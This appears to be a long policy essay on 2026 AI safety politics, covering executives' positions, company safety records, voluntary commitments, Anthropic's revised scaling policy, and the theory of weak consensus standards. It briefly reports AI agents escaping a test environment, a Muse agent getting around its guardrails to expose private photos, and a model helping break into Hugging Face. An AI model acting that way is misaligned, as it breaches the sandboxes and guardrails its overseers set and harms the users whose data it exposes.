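The best defence of Zuckerberg's position is that smaller accidents usually precede catastrophes. A weakness that could cause a disaster may first cause accidents that a company can pay for, and fixing it to avoid lawsuits also lowers the risk of disaster. David Sacks takes the related view that existing product-liability and anti-fraud laws are largely sufficient for now, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

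This defence is good for agents that are merely unreliable, but weaker for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, or for a dangerous ability that appears suddenly. Zuckerberg's argument about biological weapons has the same weakness. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says developers should adjust if harmful examples emerge. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and materials may well be easier to control. But if the first harmful example is an engineered epidemic, developers could be adjusting only after a catastrophe.

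Legislators could partly fix this by requiring AI companies to carry insurance or by making them pay extra after near misses. Both rules would bind the whole industry, and insurers would want agreed tests before setting premiums.

### What the Muse delay shows

Meta's agent Muse sends emails, books travel and can sell a user's car. Katie Paul of Reuters wrote that Meta first delayed it in April to make it more secure and released it in the United States on 8 September. Its protections include a second agent that checks Muse's planned actions and in certain cases makes it ask permission.

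Meta's decision to wait is evidence for Zuckerberg's third premise, and against the suggestion, sometimes made by advocates of coordination, that competition makes waiting impossible. OpenAI also paused parts of the development of its Astra model over the summer. Axios (2026) reported that this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns.

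But Meta held back a consumer product whose flaws would have hurt its own customers, which is when the market gives a company the strongest incentive to be careful. Meta did not stop building models. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios in early September that "we have not yet had to pause", although the company had spent more on safety and had more powerful models in development. Amodei's proposal concerns the development of such models, and the Muse delay offers very little evidence about that.

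Meta also decided by itself when Muse was ready. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said that the extra work had let the company hit "the minimum bar". That same week, employees testing Muse were still reporting serious flaws, according to internal posts that Paul saw. One agent, asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Meta may have been right that the remaining problems were tolerable, but nobody outside the company had agreed in advance on what counted as tolerable.

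A laboratory can accept a delay to a new product more easily than a delay to its main model when a rival is about to overtake it. Zuckerberg argues in the August essay that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to this "will inherently fall behind". If he is right, a careful laboratory that holds back alone gives up the lead to a less careful one. Each might prefer a slower pace and still refuse to slow down first, which is the usual argument for an agreement.

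His pledge about computing power does not solve the problem. He accepts that self-improvement might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same power supply. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and gives 80 to customers and 20 to a self-improving system. If the system's share becomes 100 times as efficient and the customers' share does not, the system's share will be worth 2,000 of the original units, or 25 times the customers' share. The pledge keeps people ahead only if the company quickly passes the improvement on to them.

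Zuckerberg replies that several laboratories could reach this stage at about the same time and check each other. He also accepts that laboratories "should coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour in a self-improving system. He and Amodei therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested, since both would coordinate but Zuckerberg would wait for a warning sign. Amodei's approach seems more practical because competitors need a shared definition of harmful behaviour, a way to exchange evidence and some means of checking each other, and they cannot work these out in the week that they need them.

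### How much does a month matter against China?

Zuckerberg warned in the essay that any policy slowing American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. He reasoned that AI companies copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable.

Meta held Muse back even though it resists a common standard. The two are less inconsistent than they look, because one company's delay leaves its American competitors free to continue, while a national rule would hold up all of them. Muse was also a consumer agent, and Meta kept improving the models it was built on.

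It is harder to say how much a month's delay would hurt the country. A review before release postpones sales and use, but the developer can keep training, and under Zuckerberg's checkpoint plan the government would already have the model. The company would lose revenue and users, which matters to Meta. But foreign laboratories cannot easily copy a model that is not yet on sale, so a later release might delay copying too. Zuckerberg defends distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and wants American companies to publish more models that anyone can download. Both practices make it easier for Chinese laboratories to catch up.

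He could answer that the lead that matters is in adoption. He thinks that if people everywhere build on American models, those models will spread democratic values and support the American economy, and that developers abroad who adopt a Chinese alternative during a given month may be hard to win back. This is plausible, particularly for open models, but it concerns market share more than which country has the most capable AI.

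In the essay, Zuckerberg also softens the warning by allowing that taking more time over new risks may be safer when the American lead is longer than a few months. He mainly objects to a fixed waiting period for every model. His argument barely applies to shared test methods, incident reporting or evaluators inside a company, because none of these has to delay a release.

His alternative also has an advantage over Hassabis's 30-day review. Officials would see a model earlier, during training, though they would have no power to stop it. They could have examined an unreleased model like the one that helped break into Hugging Face.

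### Why Musk could agree with Amodei and oppose the body

Elon Musk largely disagrees with Zuckerberg about how dangerous AI is. He has put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10–20%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*, and testified this year that he feared a "Terminator outcome". An hour after Amodei posted his essay, Musk shared it and wrote "Dario is right."

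Musk's other statements in 2026 were mixed. In July he called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall", Fortune (2026) reported. In August, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, he was one of three executives who told Trump of their concerns about it. In early September he criticised European AI rules, saying they slowed development considerably (Knudsen, 2026, *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer*). Days before he endorsed Amodei, he suggested that a departing Anthropic researcher's warnings about extinction were part of a "psy op". The account of his opposition to the standards body comes from unnamed people, so it deserves some caution. In May he denied similar reports about an earlier order (Gulf News, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

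Even if all of these reports are true, Musk did not necessarily contradict himself, because a person can believe that AI is moving too fast and still distrust the body proposed to slow it. The three executives reportedly worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk helped found OpenAI in part because he feared that Google would control extremely powerful AI, and the plan for the body came from a Google executive. Someone with those fears could consider a badly designed regulator more dangerous than having no regulator.

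Commercial interest would produce the same pattern. A company that is behind benefits when the leaders slow down, but not when it has to follow rules they wrote. SpaceXAI seems to be behind, at least in Musk's opinion. He reportedly renamed its engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026).

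Musk may also have changed his mind between July and August, or have meant little by posting "Dario is right" on X. What he does on his own would show which. Even if he distrusts a standards body, he could let METR's evaluators into SpaceXAI without giving Google any authority over him. A news report quoted in Celebitchy's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency* said in September that SpaceXAI had set out no plan to pace or coordinate its work. Until it does, the post is evidence of what Musk thinks of the problem, but not of what solution he would accept.

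### Who would write the rules?

Vice President JD Vance shared some of the suspicion, telling reporters that companies begging the government to regulate them felt "a little bit like" a "Trojan horse". A standards body has to decide which dangers count, which tests measure them and what score is good enough, and the companies with the most testing experience are also the market leaders. Hassabis's proposed body would consult AI companies on its first tests. The rules could end up resembling what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do, even if everyone acted in good faith.

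Developers of open-weight models have the most specific version of this complaint. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a company publishes them, anyone can download, inspect and modify the model, as Fortune (2026) explained when Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The company cannot then monitor how people use the copies, repair their safeguards or take them back. A rule that developers must monitor a model after release, which is routine for a company that runs the model on its own servers, therefore amounts to a ban on open-weight releases.

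Some developers want to restrict distillation, while Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If three closed developers dominated the body, they could also settle this commercial dispute in their own favour and call the result a security rule.

Smaller companies worry about cost, because an audit that Google would barely notice could be a large expense for a developer of business AI such as Canada's Cohere. Thresholds like those in Anthropic's June framework can address much of this concern. They would not help Meta or SpaceXAI, but both can afford an audit.

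These objections are good reasons to change the design of an AI standards body, but weaker reasons to have none. The body could copy FINRA's majority of outside governors, reserve seats for open-weight and small developers, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. It could also test open models more strictly before release instead of monitoring them afterwards. If a company refuses to take part, the rules will be written by whoever stays, which is the outcome it objects to. Zuckerberg may understand this. In one of two accounts relayed by Mint, he did not ask Trump to drop the body and only urged him to appoint people who favour light regulation.

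### Huang's objection to the warnings

Jensen Huang doubts that the danger calls for a new institution. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he argued at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. He reasoned that humans can control AI systems because they build them, so there is less need for regulation or a slowdown. He added that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, and that the market would hold it to account. Zuckerberg said he agreed.

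A developer that builds a model can't necessarily control it. OpenAI built the agents that escaped from its test environment. Developers train modern models rather than write them line by line, and much alignment research exists because they cannot fully predict or explain how those models behave.

A problem can call for both engineering and law. Aircraft safety is an engineering problem, and the law requires manufacturers to show regulators their work. Huang's rule about releases would also not cover the period before release, when both OpenAI's and Meta's models broke into other companies.

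Still, his position has some merit. Engineers, not lawyers, fixed the weaknesses that outside evaluators found in OpenAI's monitoring, and a law that prescribed today's methods might soon require the wrong ones. Amodei has made the same complaint about rigid checklists. But if this is a matter for engineers, their opinion should count, and more than a thousand employees of AI laboratories signed the petition asking for the ability to slow down.

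### Why do the companies differ?

The simplest explanation is that their leaders hold different beliefs about risk. Zuckerberg told Heath (2026) that he wrote his essay partly to dispute the common Silicon Valley belief that strong models are inherently dangerous and so only a few should control them. He thought that "people needed to hear the alternative view." Huang sounds equally sincere. But Musk has given a higher probability of extinction than most people would tolerate in any other industry, yet he reportedly opposed the body. A leader whose beliefs about risk make him want a slower pace may still distrust whoever would enforce it.

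Musk's position in the race is a better guide to his stance, and the same explanation fits Meta. Bernoff's *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* argues that market leaders keep their technology to themselves, while companies that are behind call for openness, which erodes the leaders' advantage. It places Meta in the third tier of AI developers and SpaceXAI in the second. A company that is behind may still have reason to support some slowdowns. A ceiling on model capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, whereas a limit on how fast each company may improve would keep them in the same order. Meta should much prefer the ceiling if its stance depends on its rank, but dislike both if its stance depends on Zuckerberg's stated philosophy. Zuckerberg's attitude after Meta catches up, if it does, would also help show which explanation is right.

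Meta may resist a common standard because of who its customers are. Zuckerberg says that most other laboratories build for companies and governments, while Meta builds for individuals. Corporate buyers can demand an audit before they sign a contract, and individuals almost never do, so a safety certificate is worth more to a company that sells to businesses. Meta also relies on advertising and wants to get AI to billions of people quickly, but advertising alone doesn't explain its resistance, because Google relies largely on advertising too and proposed the standards body. Meta has started selling coding tools and access to its models to developers. If it becomes more supportive of common standards as that business grows, that would support the explanation based on customers.

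Publishing model weights gives Meta a legitimate practical reason to object to some rules, but not to incident reporting or pre-release testing, which are compatible with open release. Meta's response to a standard with separate rules for open models would therefore show how much of its resistance comes from open weights. The resistance of SpaceXAI and Nvidia would need other explanations.

Founder control helps explain why one person's opinion can become a company's position overnight. Zuckerberg describes Meta as "a founder-controlled company", and Musk dominates his companies in much the same way. Neither has to persuade many colleagues before he calls the president or changes his mind. Founder control does not predict which position a founder will take. Meta's new board procedure offers a modest test of Zuckerberg's control, because the independent directors would show real power if they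 blocked a model he wanted to release.

Huang has the most obvious financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips for training models and a slower race might mean fewer orders. Musk now has a similar interest, since SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. But a slowdown would not necessarily reduce demand by much, because customers would still use existing models, and safety research and testing also need chips. Rules that restrict computing power directly threaten Nvidia's business, while audits and incident reports hardly affect it. If Huang opposes both kinds of rules equally strongly, chip sales cannot be his only reason.

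Public statements will not show which of these explanations applies, because a chief executive would write much the same essay out of commercial interest as out of sincere belief. Companies' responses to a revised offer would reveal more. If the sponsors of a standards body gave outsiders a majority, guaranteed open-weight developers a seat and dropped any fixed delay before release, a company that had objected mainly to the design would have reason to join. One that still refused would have to give a different reason.

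## Do the companies' records match their stated positions?

AI developers have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, so their record can be compared with what their chief executives said in 2026. Two groups have tried to score that record. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies' safety practices about twice a year. The table shows both results beside each company's position.

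| Company | Position in autumn 2026 | First safety framework | EU code of practice | White House commitments met by end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding law, outside evaluators, speed limits | September 2023 | Signed | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Act now and accept some delay | December 2023 | Signed | 83% | C |
| Google | Test models through a standards body | May 2024 | Signed | 77% | C |
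| Meta | Each laboratory can be careful alone | February 2025 | Refused | 67% | D+ |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorses a slower pace but reportedly opposed the standards body | Draft February 2025, final version August 2025 | Safety chapter only | Never signed | F |
| Nvidia | Safety is an engineering problem | By March 2025 | Not signed | 50% | Not graded |

The companies that favour coordination have better records by these measures. But the measures mostly capture what companies publish, and the three leaders look less consistent once a promise becomes hard to keep.

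### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually signed the eight commitments, which included testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The wording was loose, so Wang and colleagues turned it into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

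OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The average was 53%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

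A company that guards its weights well but does not say so publicly scores zero on this test, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. A company that made only text models received all four points for labelling AI-generated images and sound, which are worth 13 percentage points. Meta received its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

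The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%, a gap that is probably too large for these quirks to explain. The Forum publishes advice on carrying out such commitments, so membership may have helped. But companies that already had safety teams and publicized them were probably more likely to join.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

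The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what a company does but relies more on opinion. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Each expert could decide how much weight to give an indicator. On a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

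Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had hardly changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Meta, which would reject coordination in September, had risen from 1.10, while xAI, whose owner would applaud Amodei, had fallen from 1.17. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure for connecting dangerous test results to release decisions.

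The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the embedded evaluators. It was also not a neutral sample of opinion, since two of the reviewers, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are outspoken critics of the industry. A panel less worried about extinction might have given every company higher grades, though it's harder to see why it would have put xAI ahead of Anthropic.

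### Who published a safety framework?

The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for the other two, which adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. It missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August.

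METR had counted twelve policies by March 2025, so several of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul did not have one. According to the Future of Life Institute, one signatory, China's Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026. The institute also urged another signatory, France's Mistral, to publish a full one.

Most of the large American developers kept this promise more or less on time. It was easy to keep because each company decided what its framework would contain.

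### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that companies can adopt to show that they comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the last applies only to the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

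By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the EU Commission's AI code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Its signing of the safety chapter is one of the few cases where xAI's conduct fits Musk's warnings about dangerous AI.

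In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still listed xAI under one chapter only and did not list Meta, Nvidia or the main Chinese developers. Staying out does not exempt them from the law, since the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that don't sign to demonstrate compliance by other means. That obligation matters more now because the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order a recall were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

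Signing the code is weak evidence of good practice. Mistral signed all of it and came last in the July index, well below Meta, which refused to sign. Meta's refusal shows that it will stay out of a voluntary standard that its main American rivals have joined, even when joining would make its legal position easier. The refusal does not show that Meta ignores safety rules.

### Promises that depend on competitors

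A conditional commitment is a promise to take a precaution only if competitors take a comparable one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all include some version of this in their safety frameworks, but the conditions differ.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. First, OpenAI is supposed to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

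Google DeepMind's 2025 framework makes the condition easier to meet. It recommends its protective measures to the whole industry and says Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google could therefore decline to adopt the measures because other developers haven't, even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

Anthropic's wording is the most detailed. In the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks every developer should do. Of its recommendations for the industry, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour would create an obligation:

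| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that its lead is significant |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
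| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in the most likely situation, where it is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak. Its promise to match careful companies no longer applies if even one company at the frontier is careless. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is and how strong the evidence about its rivals is.

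The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not qualify if AI is speeding up research dramatically but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI-assisted research had sped up progress drastically, so whether Anthropic is obliged to delay could soon depend on this definition.

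Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to doing so. OpenAI's clause is stricter as written, because a rival has to act first and OpenAI has to announce its response. It may not be much stricter in practice, since OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

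Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had no such conditions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Some readers doubt that this was ever a promise to pause even if competitors did not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to an early description of such policies that promised delays without mentioning competitors, but also expressed concern about rules that only responsible companies would follow. But Anthropic itself now describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

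Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, mainly because of what it called a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

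Anthropic had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials end. The company applied the safeguards anyway, but it could hardly persuade other firms and governments to act on evidence that left its own staff unsure.

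Anthropic's other reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of implementing the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

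These are respectable reasons, but Anthropic could have foreseen most of them in 2023, when it made the pledge and gained a reputation from it. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, usually because competitors are not pausing. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it faced that situation.

In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers and grade itself against public safety goals. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged the company to reverse its retreat on pausing, but they raised their grade for its safety framework from C+ in December to B- in July, apparently because they thought the policy had improved overall.

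Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise as it came due. Its 2023 policy sorted safeguards into numbered levels and committed the company to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined level 4 in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

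### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Signatories included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Nate Soares, who wants superintelligence research stopped, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

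*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety policy in February, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage.

The evidence for the charge about self-improvement is in Anthropic's share prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and lists this as a potential competitive advantage. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, the month Amodei called for a speed limit on this kind of development. A company can ask for a limit on everyone and still develop at full speed until there is one without contradicting itself, but investors who bought shares because of the virtuous cycle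 may not welcome the limit.

The charge about the safety policy is right in substance, but the statement's word "quietly" does not fairly describe the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained the same day. It better describes the 2025 episode, when Anthropic dropped a promise about level 4 without explicitly mentioning it in the main version history. Readers had to find the change in a marked-up PDF. On lobbying, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

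Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei had already answered similar criticism in October, in a long reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. He listed steps that had cost the company money. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. It had Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when it had better protections against their use for hacking. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were real, but thinks that other considerations forced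 Anthropic to act in several cases.

The signatories did not have to show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, and probably could not have. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first with a grade of C+. That grade was low enough that he could sign without contradicting the ranking.

### Where conduct contradicts the rhetoric

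Zuckerberg's case against an industry agreement depends on each laboratory being able to slow down alone. But the institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to do so. Zuckerberg also called independent evaluation best practice in September, but in July the reviewers were still asking Meta to set up a way of auditing its safety framework. Meta may have done so since, but if not, he was recommending something his company did only in part.

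In February, Anthropic argued that a company could not promise to hold back alone, yet that same month it began holding back Mythos. This is better evidence for Zuckerberg's argument than his own example, because Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model, while Muse was a new consumer product. But Anthropic delayed only the general release. OpenAI's pause in training, which a spokesperson cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), affected development itself, though it came after a serious accident.

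In September, Altman emphasized making the development process safe. Two months earlier, the reviewers had been urging OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model internally before staff used it widely, instead of afterwards. His position may reflect a lesson from the Hugging Face break-in. If so, OpenAI's older record is a weaker guide to its future conduct.

Google's Hassabis wants outside tests that could eventually keep a model off the market, but the reviewers could not tell which body inside Google, if any, could stop a release against its executives' wishes. SpaceXAI has the widest gap. Musk warns that AI could kill everyone, yet according to the reviewers, his company's tests did not cover AI's ability to do AI research, the main danger described in the essay he endorsed.

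### Conduct under a new standard

Most companies would probably sign a new standard and produce the documents it requires, since they did so after Seoul and expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. They would probably do less well on expensive work that outsiders can't see, such as protecting model weights.

Provisions that could delay an important model are the most likely to fail. Four leading developers have already weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Each company could rewrite its own policy. A new standard could require an outside body to approve such changes, or at least require notice. If Anthropic's 2023 policy had required a year's notice, its pledge to pause would still have been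 in force in autumn 2026, when Amodei was warning that progress had become too fast.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably follow most of a standard they had helped write, at least until it delayed a flagship model. Meta might well refuse to sign but follow part of the standard anyway. It stayed out of the European code, but its safety grade rose over the following year. SpaceXAI might sign the parts Musk likes, but its record gives little reason to expect it to carry them out unless somebody checked. These forecasts are based on only a few episodes per company, and a change of leadership or a serious accident could make any of them wrong.

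## Why can a standard that every company accepts be too weak?

A standard that needs every company's consent can be no stricter than the least willing company will accept. The independent experts who wrote the European code of practice did not need Meta's consent, and Meta stayed out. A negotiator who wants Meta's signature has to offer terms that Meta will accept. The resulting standard may change almost nothing, even if every company signs and obeys it.

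### The least willing company sets the limit

The political scientist Arild Underdal described this problem in a 1980 book about fishing in the north-east Atlantic, and it became known as the "law of the least ambitious program". Hovi and Sprinz list its three assumptions in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*: an agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers, each party judges a proposal by its expected consequences, and each cares only about the consequences for itself. The parties can therefore adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

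How much a company will accept depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses. Suppose a standard would cost a developer $200 million a year in testing and delays and bring it no direct benefit. If refusing costs nothing, the developer should refuse. If refusing would lose it $300 million of business from corporate customers, it should sign, even though its opinion of the standard hasn't changed. Meta could comfortably refuse in autumn 2026 because few of its customers would ask for an audit, the White House plan had stalled, and its agent Muse had reached the top of Apple's App Store.

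Advocates of a strict standard can therefore try to make it harder for a reluctant company to refuse, rather than persuade it. In the 1980s European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants under a rule that gave each government a veto, and Britain wanted the weakest limits. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave way. Governments can also change the voting rule. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under the unanimity rule and succeeded once a majority could decide.

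The order in which companies vote on proposals can also affect which standard they adopt. A strict company and a lax one might both prefer any standard to none. If they vote on the strict standard first, the lax company can reject it, knowing that the strict company will settle for a mild one. But if the mild standard comes first, the strict company can reject it and leave the lax company to choose between the strict standard and no standard. This works only if the lax company would prefer a strict standard to none, so the result again depends on its outside option.

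According to Hovi and Sprinz, Underdal later narrowed his law, limiting a real veto to parties that the others cannot do without. The Kyoto climate treaty, for example, took effect even though the United States had rejected it. Whether the other AI developers can do without Meta or SpaceXAI depends on how the danger arises.

### Why full compliance can mean very little

A company will usually keep a promise to do what it was already doing. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this argument about treaties. Other scholars had noticed that governments mostly obey treaties although hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues answered with a story about a school board member who attends concerts after her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes and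 decides that rehearsals are useless, not realising that the orchestras have switched to easier music.

Governments can choose treaties that are easy to keep, so Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves its members from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%, which was close to what both had planned. Countries could comply fully with such a treaty while showing very little restraint.

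Deeper agreements are harder to sustain. In a numerical example, Downs and colleagues imagine two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would like to enjoy the other's cut without making its own. If one cheats, the other can punish it by suspending the deal. Threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the temptation to cheat generally grows faster than the benefits as the agreement deepens.

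Under the 2023 White House commitments, AI companies likewise published far more evidence that they were reporting their models' abilities, which helps sell the models, than that they were protecting model weights. The percentage of signatories that comply with a new standard is therefore a poor measure of its value. An auditor should record what each company does before it signs, and then measure what changes.

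The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised argue that many breaches come from vague rules or an inability to comply, and that help and openness work better than punishment. This is plausible for the strictest information security, which perhaps no AI company can yet achieve, but less so when a company could delay a release and doesn't want to.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Five companies have safety practices rated from 0 to 10, and each has a limit on how strict a standard it would sign.

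| Company | Level now | Strictest level it would accept | Yearly chance of a serious accident now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 5% |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5% |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5% |
| D | 3 | 4 | 7% |
| E | 2 | 2 | 8% |

Each company's yearly chance of a serious accident is 0.10 × (1 − level/10), and the accidents are independent. The chance that no company has an accident in a given year is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.92, or about 73.4%. That leaves a 26.6% chance of at least one accident.

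If all five companies have to agree, the standard cannot be higher than 2, because E won't accept anything higher. All five already meet that standard, so even if they all sign it and an auditor confirms full compliance, the risk will still be 26.6%.

| Outcome | Levels of A to E | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 26.6% |
| Standard of 2, and nobody changes anything | 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 26.6% |
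| Standard of 2, and everyone sinks to it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 34.1% |
| A, B and C adopt a standard of 7 without the others | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2 | 21.9% |
| Each company does the most it would accept | 7, 7, 7, 4, 2 | 21.1% |
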